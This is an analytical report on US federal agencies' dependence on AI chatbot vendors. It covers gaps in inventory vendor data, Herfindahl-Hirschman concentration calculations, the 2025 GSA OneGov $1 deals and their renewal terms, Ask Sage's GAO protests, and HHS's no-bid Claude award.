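The vendor field could answer some of these questions if agencies filled it in. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* examines the 445 "high-impact" uses, those where AI is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences. Agencies wrote something in the vendor field for 115 of these uses and left it blank for 330, or 74%. High-impact uses make up only an eighth of the inventory, and many are in health care and law enforcement, so the rate for ordinary chatbots could differ. Some fields may also be blank because the agency built its own system and had no vendor to name.

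Some of the completed fields don't identify a vendor either. The FBI listed the vendor of four systems as "AI Service Provider". Immigration and Customs Enforcement wrote "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for another four, and a Department of Energy laboratory entered "Python", a programming language.

Even the useful answers would be hard to add up, because agencies enter OpenAI's name in different ways. The Drug Enforcement Administration entered "OpenAI" for a chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal policy. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote "Open AI" for one system and "Microsoft" for Copilot. The Social Security Administration put "Microsoft / OpenAI" for two tools, including the Policy Assistance Tool. A search for "OpenAI" would miss the Oak Ridge system, and grouping the entries by vendor name would list OpenAI under three names.

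A careful inventory entry can still reveal dependence that contract data would miss. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses Mobile Fortify, a face recognition system with technology from the Japanese company NEC. The agency reports in its entry that it gets access through Customs and Border Protection and has no contract with NEC. If other agencies described their chatbots in this much detail, an analyst could trace many of them to a developer.

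The inventories indicate that agencies rely heavily on outside companies and that chatbots are widespread. Brookings found that most of the 2025 entries had no information on how the agency had developed the system. Among the more than 1,600 that did, contractors had at least some part in developing 63% of the systems, and 72% of those in full deployment. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported deploying at least one major chatbot, according to FedScoop. But Ueland's figure counts an agency with one chatbot the same as an agency with four, so it is a poor measure of whether agencies have a choice.

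All of this depends on what agencies choose to report about themselves. Brookings found that some offices were unsure what to include and a few had listed statistical programming languages as AI uses. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 update their inventories to add missing information and make the data follow OMB's guidance. The combined list is a reasonable guide to the kinds of work agencies do with AI, but small differences between suppliers could easily come from how offices fill in the form.

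### Proposals for better records

Tillipman, the procurement scholar who expects agencies to lose bargaining power at renewal, proposes that they track their dependence on AI products. An agency that did this during a promotion would know how much of its work relied on the product before it had to negotiate the next price. She also wants GSA to require public disclosure of a deal's terms, including those that apply after the promotion, as a condition of joining OneGov. Outsiders could then see what an agency is likely to pay if it keeps using the product.

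Companies that sell to the government have asked for some of the same information. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* describes a white paper from the Center for Procurement Advocacy, whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In the paper, the center calls for a public list of OneGov discounts with their expiry dates, expected price rises and participating agencies. It also wants agencies to record each product's number of users or transactions, full price and measurable benefit before renewing it.

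The list would be valuable because GSA's order totals can't show which agencies bought which product. But the center's members also have a commercial interest in the paper's recommendations. The paper recommends that agencies buy integrated AI platforms that offer many models, rather than individual models, and argues that this would reduce lock-in. Amazon and Google already sell such platforms. Agencies might then find it easier to change models but harder to leave the platform. Award data would also become less informative, because the platform company would be the contractor whichever developer's model officials used.

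Brookings proposes that every entry in the combined inventory list have a consistent identification number and that agencies be as specific as they can. With such numbers, a researcher could follow a system like StateChat from one year to the next. But the State Department could replace Claude with GPT-4.1 and still file the same entry under the same number, since OMB doesn't ask which model a system uses.

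OMB could fix that by adding fields for the developer and the model version. Carvão and colleagues, who found that models interpret the same policy differently, already advise agencies to keep this information.

Usage should also become easier to measure as vendors move to charging by the token, because they have to count an agency's tokens to bill it. Agencies could publish those counts for each model and office. The breakdown by office would matter most, because a programmer's tokens would still far outnumber a lawyer's in an agency-wide total. For an office that writes AI policy, the breakdown would come closer to showing a developer's share of use than anything the government publishes now.

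## Calculating how concentrated agencies' AI use is

Even if agencies published those token counts, an analyst would still have to turn them into a measure of concentration. The result would depend on what the analyst counted, whether they assigned shares to vendors or developers, and whether they calculated concentration for the whole government or for each agency. Any of these choices can completely change the result.

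### Three ways to summarise a set of shares

The simplest measure is the largest supplier's share. If 60% of an agency's AI users work mainly with ChatGPT, the figure is 60%. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the remaining use is divided among other suppliers. The figure would be 50% both for an agency that splits its use evenly between two suppliers and for one that gives half to one supplier and 5% to each of ten others.

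The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes between them. The analyst squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The first agency's index is 50² + 50² = 5,000. The second agency's is 50² + (10 × 5²) = 2,750. An agency with a single supplier has the maximum index, 100² = 10,000. Because the shares are squared, large suppliers count for much more than small ones, so an analyst who overlooks a few tiny suppliers will still get nearly the right answer.

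Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of suppliers, which is how many equal-sized suppliers would produce the same HHI. It is 2 for the first agency and about 3.6 for the second, even though the second has eleven suppliers.

The HHI is also relevant to algorithmic monoculture because, divided by 10,000, it is the chance that two randomly chosen units have the same supplier. If an office prepares many memos, each with one developer's model, and its HHI by memo is 5,000, then two memos picked at random have a 50% chance of sharing a model and therefore being prone to the same omissions.

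For all three measures, the analyst has to decide what to include in the total. If the analyst treats the 102 Copilot and 25 Claude entries that Government Executive counted in the 2025 AI inventory as the whole market, the HHI is about 6,840. If the analyst divides by all 3,611 entries instead, the two products add fewer than nine points to the HHI. The right total would be every entry that runs on a large language model, but the inventory doesn't identify those consistently.

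### The merger threshold

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use the HHI to assess mergers between competitors. Guideline 1 of their 2023 *Merger Guidelines* calls a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The enforcers presume that a merger will harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. Companies can try to rebut the presumption.

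The 1,800 level dates from 1982. The enforcers raised it to 2,500 in 2010, for mergers that add more than 200 points, and the 2023 guidelines lowered it back to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Trump administration kept the lower level. MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain* reports that both enforcers would keep applying the guidelines, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law-firm review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current.

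But 1,800 is a poor test of whether an agency depends on an AI supplier. It is equivalent to about 5.6 equal suppliers, so an agency needs at least six to score below it. An agency that divided its work evenly among ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would score 2,500 and count as highly concentrated, although it could lose any one of them and continue three quarters of its AI-assisted work. Nearly every agency would probably fail, so the test would do little to identify those that depend heavily on one supplier.

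An agency could also pass the merger test and still be dependent. Suppose it uses six products equally, each for a job the others can't do. Its index is 1,667, but whenever a supplier leaves, one of those jobs stops. The test is mainly meant to assess whether a deal would reduce competition among sellers, not how easily one buyer could replace the products it uses.

Under a less prominent part of the guidelines, enforcers may count the significant competitors when market shares are hard to measure. This method may suit agencies better, because they could count the developers whose models they have approved and their staff regularly use, even if they don't know exactly how much work each one gets.

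### Illustration 1: weighting by price

Suppose an agency took up three of the 2025 offers and paid $1 for ChatGPT, $1 for Claude and $0.47 for Gemini. ChatGPT and Claude would each account for 40.5% of the $2.47 total, and Gemini for 19%. The HHI would be about 3,640, which corresponds to 2.7 suppliers with equal shares.

This figure measures how concentrated the agency's spending is, not its use. Suppose 9,000 of the agency's staff use ChatGPT, 900 use Claude and 100 use Gemini. The index calculated from users is then 8,182. If the ChatGPT users switched to Gemini and the Gemini users switched to ChatGPT, Gemini would have 90% of the users but still only 19% of the spending, because Google charged 53 cents less than the other vendors.

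Spending reflects use better when vendors charge by the token, but prices per token vary widely. InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) reports that Microsoft's new programming model costs a twentieth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through the API. If that ratio held for every token, an agency that used the same number of tokens on each model would have an index of 5,000 by tokens but about 9,090 by dollars, which would make it look almost wholly dependent on Anthropic.

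### Illustration 2: vendors and developers

Now suppose an analyst knows each vendor's share of an agency's AI use: Microsoft has 40%, Google 25%, OpenAI 20% and Anthropic 15%. The HHI by vendor is 2,850. Microsoft's product is Copilot, which can run on other companies' models, while in this example the other three vendors supply only their own models.

If Copilot ran wholly on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's share by developer would be 60% and the index would be 4,450. Combining two shares raises the index by twice their product, here 2 × 40 × 20 = 1,600 points. Although no companies have merged, that is sixteen times the increase that counts as significant under the merger guidelines.

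Other divisions of Copilot's 40% give quite different results.

| How the analyst assigns Copilot's 40% | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Microsoft, as the vendor | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 2,850 | 3.5 |
| All to OpenAI | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 4,450 | 2.2 |
| Half to OpenAI, half to Anthropic | 40 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 3,450 | 2.9 |
| 5 to OpenAI, 10 to Anthropic, 25 to Microsoft's own models | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 | 4.0 |

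The second and last rows show the extremes. An analyst with perfect data on vendors but none on which models Copilot used could say only that the index by developer was between 2,500 and 4,450.

The row that best matches actual use has changed. In early 2026, the all-OpenAI row fairly described Copilot in Microsoft's government clouds. Microsoft said that Copilot there used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for chat, GPT-5 for reasoning and GPT-4o for images. A Microsoft support page said Claude was unavailable there because the arrangement for offering it did not yet have FedRAMP certification.

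According to *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud GCC* (2026), a blog post on Microsoft's plans, administrators in the company's least restricted government cloud would be able to switch on Claude from July, and staff could start using it in August. Claude stays off unless an administrator opts in, and the basic version of Copilot Chat doesn't include it. Two agencies with identical Copilot licences may now use different developers' models, and officials in an agency that has opted in can choose a model for each task.

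Microsoft also develops AI models for its own products. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that the company was using its in-house MAI models for some features instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*, an article on a French site for programmers, says the change affects products including GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook, with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint to follow. In November, Microsoft presented another MAI model for Excel formulas, text in Word and conversations in Teams. It is unclear whether Microsoft's government clouds use any of these models yet.

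In the commercial version of Microsoft's Copilot, software increasingly chooses which model to use. *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026) describes a router that sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. If agencies get the same system, surveys asking officials which model they use won't be reliable, and analysts will need Microsoft's logs.

In this example, adding model developers to Copilot lowers the index calculated by developer but leaves the index calculated by vendor at 2,850. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) likewise thinks adding Claude shifts the lock-in risk to Microsoft's platform.

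To study data breaches or outages, the analyst would have to group the shares by the company that runs the servers instead. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI models that OpenAI operates from those that Microsoft operates on its Azure cloud. Both have the same developer, but a failure at one operator needn't affect the other.

### Illustration 3: the government and its agencies

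Three agencies have the same number of AI users. Everyone at the first uses ChatGPT, everyone at the second uses Claude and everyone at the third uses Gemini. Across the three agencies, each developer has a third of the users, so the HHI is 3,333, but within each agency it is 10,000.

If each agency instead divided its users evenly among the three products, the index would be 3,333 for each agency and for all of them combined. The combined index is the same in both arrangements, but losing a supplier would affect the agencies differently. If the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude, as he did in February 2026, one agency in the first arrangement would lose all of its AI tools and the others would lose none. In the second arrangement, a third of each agency's users would lose their tool, and the agency could move them to products their colleagues already knew.

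An analyst can capture this difference by calculating the index for each agency and averaging the results, weighted by number of users. The average is 10,000 in the first arrangement and 3,333 in the second. This average can still hide small offices that depend on one developer. If one large agency has 9,000 users spread evenly over three developers, and ten 100-person policy offices each rely on a single developer, the weighted average is only 4,000, even though every policy office is at 10,000. Publishing the index for each office would avoid the problem.

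### Choosing what to count

An analyst can calculate shares of dollars, licences, people, text, purposes or documents.

| Unit | What it captures | Main distortion | Available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Where an agency's money goes | Discounts and differences in price | Partly public, often under a reseller's name |
| Licences | How many people could use a product | Accounts that nobody uses | Some inventories, in broad ranges |
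| Active users | How many people do use it | Daily and monthly users count the same | Vendors and agencies can count them but rarely publish |
| Tokens | How much text a model reads and writes | Programming can swamp other work | Billing records, mostly unpublished |
| Use cases | How many purposes a product serves | One entry may cover five people or thousands | Public for most civilian agencies, often without the developer |
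| Policy documents | How much policy work involves a model | A short note counts the same as a major rule | Apparently none published |

Spending by vendor is a reasonable measure for questions about bargaining power, provided the analyst uses the prices that will apply after any promotion ends. The number of active users is better for estimating how many people an agency would have to retrain if it changed products. The closest unit for measuring a model's influence on AI policy is the policy document, grouped by model developer.

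To count policy documents, an office would have to record which developer's model officials used for each document and what they used it for. If an official summarised public comments with Claude and corrected the grammar with Copilot, crediting the two tools equally would understate Claude's part. The office could avoid this by calculating separate shares for research, drafting and review. These records and shares would not show whether the official accepted what the model wrote.

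Measuring use in different units can also give similar indices for different situations. Suppose 75% of an agency's active users mainly use ChatGPT, 15% use Gemini and 10% use Claude, for an HHI of 5,950. But the Claude users are programmers, and Claude accounts for 70% of the tokens, ChatGPT for 20% and Gemini for 10%, for an HHI of 5,400. The two indices are close even though the largest supplier is ChatGPT by users and Claude by tokens. A published HHI should therefore always come with the name and share of the largest supplier.

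Missing data also makes the index uncertain. Suppose an agency can trace 40% of its use to one developer and 20% to another, but can't identify the developer for the rest. Its index could be as low as about 2,000, if many small developers share the rest, or as high as 6,800, if the first developer accounts for all of it. The agency should publish that range instead of calculating shares from only the 60% it can trace.

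Companies' annual reports have similar gaps. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) searched them for the names of AI vendors. Microsoft appeared in 98 of the 2025 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Only 29.2% of the reports that mentioned AI named any vendor, so Microsoft's actual lead could be larger or smaller.

### Published figures

No one seems to have published a concentration index for government agencies' use of AI models, in the United States or elsewhere. The nearest figures are for other government purchases and for links between AI companies.

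Hyatt (2023), in *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base*, calculated HHIs for US federal contracts. He used USAspending.gov data on the dollars committed each year, treated each category of product or service as a separate market, and grouped subsidiaries under their parent companies. He averaged the markets' HHIs, weighted by government spending. From 2010 to 2019 the average was mostly just below 1,500, both for the Defense Department and for all other agencies combined. A market split equally among seven suppliers would have about the same HHI.

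Hyatt also examined five large markets separately, including a broad one for information technology and telecommunications. Only the market for drugs was highly concentrated by the 2010 standard, and the other four were below 1,500. His method would be hard to apply to AI models, because contract data often doesn't identify the developer and a category as broad as information technology includes much more than chatbots. The procurement lawyer who warned of "cognitive incumbency" describes a much more closed market in Garland (2025), a paper supported by the trade association NetChoice. He says Microsoft, Adobe, Oracle, Salesforce and ServiceNow dominate commercial software in the federal government. Both could be right, since a few firms can dominate software while the wider category stays fairly open.

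In a British example closer to software, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) analysed six kinds of system that local councils buy, such as those for housing and adult social care. MHCLG's *Guidance note* (2025) reports that most of these markets had low competition when the ministry benchmarked them with the HHI, but gives no index values. The ministry combined published contracts, councils' spending data, contract registers and answers to freedom of information requests. It warns that the data is incomplete and recommends using it to identify broad patterns, not to judge particular councils or suppliers. The Government Digital Service's *Sourcing the stack for local government technology* (2025) cites the ministry's work as confirmation that a handful of suppliers dominate key areas.

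The ministry also found that suppliers often bundle several products, which would complicate any index of AI spending. If an agency pays one price for email, word processing and an AI assistant, the analyst has to decide how much of that price to attribute to the assistant.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives an index for AI models, but it measures business ties between companies. On the scale used here it is about 360, the same as for 27.6 equal companies, which would make the market look unconcentrated. The index for computing and hardware is also low, at about 540, even though the top tenth of the 740 companies in that group account for 85.5% of the ties. The paper notes that the HHI normally relies on links that reflect market strength. The index's trend may be more informative than its level, because concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026 even as more companies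 joined the network.

Unequal contract sizes can also produce a high index. If an agency awards only two contracts, worth $90 million and $10 million, its HHI by dollars is at least 8,200, even if different companies win them. *Rating government procurement markets* (Deryugina, Žaldokas and colleagues, 2025) estimates how concentrated awards should be, given the contract sizes and the number of winning firms, and then measures the excess. It applies this method to five sectors in Ukraine and EU countries and finds the largest excess in Ukrainian construction. A large excess can be a sign of corruption or collusion.

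The same adjustment would help with AI purchases, because an agency that buys one chatbot for all its staff in a single order has an index of 10,000 for that purchase, no matter how many vendors competed for it.

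## Whether the 2025 deals at a dollar or less created dependence

The end of the 2025 promotions is better evidence of dependence than a concentration index, because agencies that had paid almost nothing for a year had to decide whether to pay more. The index alone can't show whether an agency stays with its main supplier because it likes the product or because leaving is too much trouble. The new terms were milder than critics of the deals had feared. But the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then announced that it would buy Claude without a competition, mainly because it already used Claude.

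### What the vendors offered

GSA announced the deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between 6 and 21 August 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per agency | $1 | $1 | $0.47 |
| Original length | One year | Up to a year, ending 10 August 2026 | One year |
| Main product | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government | Gemini for Government |
| Extras | Training; 60 further days of unlimited use of advanced models | Technical support | Google's AI platform and tools; 20% off its own cloud services |
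| Terms by late November 2026 | 50% off token charges until December 2028 | 40% off token charges until January 2029 | $0.47 until 28 February 2027 |

As part of the ChatGPT deal, GSA (2025) promised introductory training and an online community for government users. Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* adds that OpenAI brought in the consulting firms Slalom and Boston Consulting Group to help, and agreed not to train its models on what officials typed. Free training makes a product cheaper to adopt, but staff who learn to use ChatGPT also have more to relearn if the agency later switches to another product.

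GSA advertised the Claude offer as access to Anthropic's "frontier models", but Carahsoft's purchase guide limited it to the base versions of Haiku and Sonnet. The offer excluded Opus, Anthropic's line of larger models.

Google's Gemini deal builds on an earlier 71% discount on Workspace, its email and office software, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). An agency that took up everything Google offered would have its email, some of its computing and its chatbot with one company, and would find it harder to drop any one of them.

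GSA made similar offers for xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity's research tool, priced from nothing (for Copilot's first year) to a dollar. Meta's Llama models were already free to download, so an agency that uses them pays mainly for the computers they run on and can keep running its copy even if Meta stops developing them.

As Garland pointed out, the offers generally left out the programming interface (API). GSA's announcement of the ChatGPT deal doesn't mention it. For Claude, Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* uses the word "API" once, in a list of things Claude Enterprise can connect to, alongside Slack and Notion. The word there probably refers to a way to link Claude to other software, not a year's free use of the model by an agency's own programs.

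### A dollar per agency or per user

Some news reports described the $1 price differently from the official terms. FedScoop described the extended Claude offer as $1 per user, and The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) attributes the same description to Nextgov. But GSA announced "Access for $1 Per Agency", and Carahsoft told buyers that the price was per organization.

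One order suggests that the extension didn't change this. *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* (Poulson, 2026) describes a July 2026 order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC paid Carahsoft $1 for 85 days of Claude for Government, which ran to about the end of September, well past the original expiry date. At a dollar per user, the FCC's pilot would have had one user.

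An agency with 10,000 users would owe $1 under one reading and $10,000 under the other. *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) cites a commercial price of $20 to $35 per user per month, taken from a legal protest against the deals. At those prices, the agency would normally have paid between $2.4 million and $4.2 million a year.

### The rule on buying-in

Tillipman's warning about below-cost prices is based on Section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.5* (2026), which defines *buying-in* as submitting an offer below anticipated costs while expecting to make up the loss later. The supplier might recover the loss by raising the contract amount after the award or by winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

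The buying-in section still had the same number in March 2026, although the government is rewriting the whole regulation. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025) found mostly minor updates in the September 2025 version of Part 3, which contains the section. The government proposed a formal rule in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026) names two sections that the proposed rule would delete, neither of which is the buying-in section.

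The regulation doesn't ban buying-in, but it requires the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, to make sure the supplier doesn't recover its losses through later pricing. It also advises the government to get a price commitment that covers as much of the programme as is practical. For a chatbot, that could mean a one-year contract with options for a second and third year at prices set in the contract.

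The 2025 deals almost certainly meet the first half of the definition, because running a chatbot for thousands of people costs far more than a dollar. The second half is harder to establish because it depends on what the vendors expected, and a renewal at the ordinary commercial price would be a huge increase without being artificially high.

The rule also offers little protection here because it covers follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis", in which the government examines what the supplier spends. For commercial products, agencies generally compare market prices instead, so an agency renewing ChatGPT would have little reason to find out how much OpenAI lost in the first year.

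Agencies didn't get a commitment on what they would pay after the deals ended. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in* (2026) looked at Carahsoft's offer pages in August 2026, about a month before the deals were due to end. According to Google's page, customers would have to renew at a price per user. OpenAI's page mentioned price tiers based on the number of users, and Anthropic's gave only an end date. OpenAI then began charging by the token and Google kept its 47-cent price, so an agency that had budgeted from those pages would have been wrong about both vendors' prices.

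### How a nearly free year can pay for itself

Economists often analyse this kind of pricing in two periods. In the first, the vendor gives up income to win customers. In the second, a customer will leave only if the vendor's price exceeds what a rival charges plus the cost of switching:

highest second-period price = rival's price + switching cost

Suppose an agency has 10,000 users and a rival charges $240 per user per year, the bottom of the commercial range. Suppose also that switching would cost the agency $100 per user in retraining and lost time, and that the vendor spends $150 per user per year to run the service. All of these numbers except the $240 are invented.

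In the first year the vendor takes in $1 and loses about $1.5 million. In the second it can charge just under $340 per user, because at any higher price the agency would save money by paying the rival $240 and covering the $100 switching cost. The vendor makes a profit of $1.9 million that year, which puts it $400,000 ahead over the two years. If switching were free, it could charge no more than $240 and would still be $600,000 behind after two years.

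The agency seems to fare better in the example than one might expect. The table compares the agency's total payments so far with what it would have paid at the rival's price from the start.

| Total paid after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal first year, then $340 per user | $1 | $3.4 million | $6.8 million | $10.2 million |
| $240 per user every year | $2.4 million | $4.8 million | $7.2 million | $9.6 million |

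The agency is dependent from the second year, in the sense that it pays $100 more per user than it would if it could leave freely. It is still better off for three years and falls behind in the fourth. An agency could therefore sensibly take a deal like this even if it knew it would be locked in.

The agency bears the $100 switching cost only once, so it shouldn't pay an extra $100 every year to avoid it. If the rival guaranteed a price of $240 a year for three years, the agency would gain by switching once the vendor's premium exceeded $100 over those years, or about $33 a year. Even if it stayed and paid that premium, it would come out ahead, because the first year at a nominal price saved it $240 per user. This assumes that the switching cost stays at $100, but it will probably grow as staff build more of their work around the product.

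The rival's price matters as much as the switching cost. In late 2026, an agency able to use Gemini could get it for 47 cents in total. Using that price in the example cuts the highest price from $340 per user to about $100. But Google's price was due to expire in February 2027, and an agency would be unwise to move 10,000 people to a new model for three months of savings.

### Ask Sage's protests

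The deals faced one legal challenge, from Ask Sage, the company run by the former Air Force official who accused the vendors of designing the deals for lock-in. It filed protests with GAO against the ChatGPT and Claude offers on 15 August 2025, and Washington Technology reported a third against Google's. Ask Sage objected to the "$1 unlimited annual license pricing structure" and asked GAO to have the dollar offers terminated. According to Bell's summary, it argued that a very low first-year price with no clear price for later years could discourage rivals from bidding in future.

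GAO did not rule on that argument because GSA had set the dollar price by modifying an existing contract. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the decision on Claude, explains that GSA added Claude to Carahsoft's schedule contract in July 2025 and later modified the contract to revise its price list. GAO hears protests about how agencies award contracts, but it generally doesn't review contract administration, which is what an agency does with a contract after the award.

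An exception covers modifications that go beyond the scope of the original contract, because the agency may then have avoided a competition that the law requires. Ask Sage invoked the exception after GSA asked GAO to dismiss the case. GAO didn't decide whether it applied, because only an actual or prospective bidder can invoke it, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's 300-odd suppliers.

Ask Sage replied that it competes with Anthropic for sales through the same reseller. GAO accepted that the deal might hurt those sales but held that a supplier's losses don't give it a direct enough interest to protest. GAO dismissed the protest against the ChatGPT deal for the same reasons that day, in a second decision also called *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025).

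Any other AI company that sells only through Carahsoft would probably have failed the same way. A competing reseller might have had standing to raise the exception, but would still have had to prove that repricing a product already on the contract changed the contract's scope. The dismissals therefore provide no evidence about whether the vendors were buying in or whether agencies became dependent.

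### What agencies got when the promotions ended

By May 2026, GSA had counted some 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access. That is the most who could have used the tools. OpenAI claimed more than a million users, but even if all of them had been federal, they would have made up less than a third of the people with access.

Anthropic's figures are also hard to interpret. The Vanguard USA reports Anthropic's claim that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, and that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February 2026. Without a starting number, an eightfold increase could mean growth from 500 people to 4,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000.

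OpenAI was the first of the three to announce new terms. Agencies can buy directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. GSA calls the pricing "stable" for the 27 months from October 2026, but its announcement gives only a 50% discount, not a price per token. Unless the contract also fixes the list price, OpenAI could raise it and agencies would pay more.

Anthropic's 40% discount followed on 27 October, four days before the dollar offer ended. Anthropic said it would extend the discount to purchases through cloud providers "in the coming months". According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026), the discount applies to all the Claude models that government customers can buy. Officials who spent a year with Haiku and Sonnet may move to larger models that cost more per token, so an agency that forecasts its bill from its records of the promotion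 could greatly underestimate it.

Agencies using Google's deal had the least notice of an extension. The deal expired on Sunday 15 November, and a new end date appeared on a government website the following Tuesday. It was the second extension in about two months. An agency can't properly compare vendors if it doesn't know what one of them will charge next week.

Still, unlike the vendor in the example above, OpenAI and Anthropic offered discounts from their normal prices, and an agency pays nothing if it doesn't use the product. The discount was also the same for agencies that had used the product for a year and those that had never tried it. Having the same price gives dependent agencies some protection, because a vendor that raises the price for everyone to exploit them may lose the new customers it wants.

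That protection will be weaker when the discounts end, around the start of 2029. By then some agencies will have used the products for more than three years, and there may be few new customers left to attract. Natalie Buda Smith, chief AI officer at the Library of Congress, compares a pilot to the down payment on a house, with the mortgage, utilities and property taxes still to come. "We tend to buy AI tools as capital, but they are really utilities", she said at an October event covered in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*.

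The savings figures should also be read with caution. GSA's September 2026 estimate of $1.4 billion for the AI deals comes to $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access, or about $33 a month, close to the top of the commercial range that Ask Sage cited. GSA didn't explain its method in the announcement, but the total is about what a year of full-price accounts for all those employees would have cost. Agencies would very likely have bought fewer. By late October GSA had raised its estimate to $1.6 billion.

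Anthropic estimated that its new discounts would save governments $1 billion. If that is 40% of the undiscounted price, the estimate also implies that governments would pay Anthropic the other 60%, or $1.5 billion.

### The health department's no-bid award

HHS rolled out Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after the dollar offer began. On 19 October 2026, it published a notice that it intended to keep buying Claude from Anthropic without competitive bidding. *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) linked the plan to the end of the dollar deal on 31 October.

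FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that HHS wanted chat, drafting, summarization, data-analysis workflows, access to applications and administrative controls. ChatGPT and Gemini can do all of these in some form. HHS argued that only Anthropic could meet its requirement, "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", because Claude belongs to Anthropic. By that reasoning, an agency could avoid competition for any product it already had.

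A spokesperson told FedScoop that the award would be a six-month "bridge", a contract to cover the gap until a longer one is ready. HHS plans to replace it with a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeat orders, and to choose several vendors for it by competition. It said it aimed to have that agreement in place before the six months were up, but didn't answer when asked whether the competition had opened.

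Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about renewals, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. If switching had become too expensive or troublesome, she said, HHS had negotiated badly despite the warnings. She thought the later explanation weakened HHS's case. The end date had been public, and Anthropic had already extended the deal by a month, so HHS had time to prepare.

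David Timm, a lawyer who handles government contract disputes, also doubted the continuity argument, because HHS had switched Claude off earlier in the year, after the president's order against Anthropic, and had been able to "muddle through", presumably with other models. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had begun moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini.

Timm's point weakens both HHS's legal case and the claim that HHS was locked in. HHS coped without Claude in the spring, so it could probably have done so again in November. It seems to have wanted to avoid a second disruption, which is a milder form of dependence than being unable to leave. There is also no sign that it would have preferred another vendor.

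The award may also be small. HHS used a simplified procedure for purchases below $350,000. For a larger purchase, it would have had to publish a formal justification. At the commercial prices Ask Sage cited, six months of access costs $120 to $210 per person, so $350,000 would cover roughly 1,700 to 2,900 people in a department that employs tens of thousands. The contract might cover only some of HHS's Claude users, or Anthropic might be charging much less than the commercial rate. HHS might also have used the wrong procedure. Timm raised this possibility because the notice gave no price.

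Eight days after the notice, GSA announced the 40% discount on Claude. HHS could then buy Claude through the schedule with no minimum purchase, although it would still have to follow the ordering rules. The gap the bridge was meant to cover had therefore largely closed before the dollar deal ended. No award or protest appears to have become public since. Timm thought a protest would have some substance, but he wondered whether OpenAI or Google would bother if HHS was already buying from them, so the lack of a challenge is only weak evidence in HHS's favour.

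### Habit or satisfaction

The renewal terms are better evidence than the HHS notice of whether vendors have exploited dependent agencies, and so far they suggest that vendors haven't. The notice is more useful for seeing how an agency behaves once its staff use a product. HHS had ten months' warning from the day it rolled out Claude, but when the promotion was about to end, it chose to continue with Claude first and hold a competition later. Tillipman had predicted this kind of inertia. She also expected price rises, which could still come when the discounts end.

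HHS may be unrepresentative, because an agency that wants a no-bid purchase may have to publish a notice, as HHS did, while one that tried ChatGPT for a year and let it lapse doesn't have to tell anyone. But many agencies may have renewed through GSA's schedule out of habit, and those orders wouldn't have produced a notice either.

GSA could settle much of this by publishing how many of the 120-odd orders agencies renewed, dropped or moved to another vendor, and how much staff used each product. If agencies mostly dropped the products their staff rarely used, that would support GSA's description of the deals as trials. If they renewed nearly everything, including products with few users, Tillipman's explanation would be more convincing.

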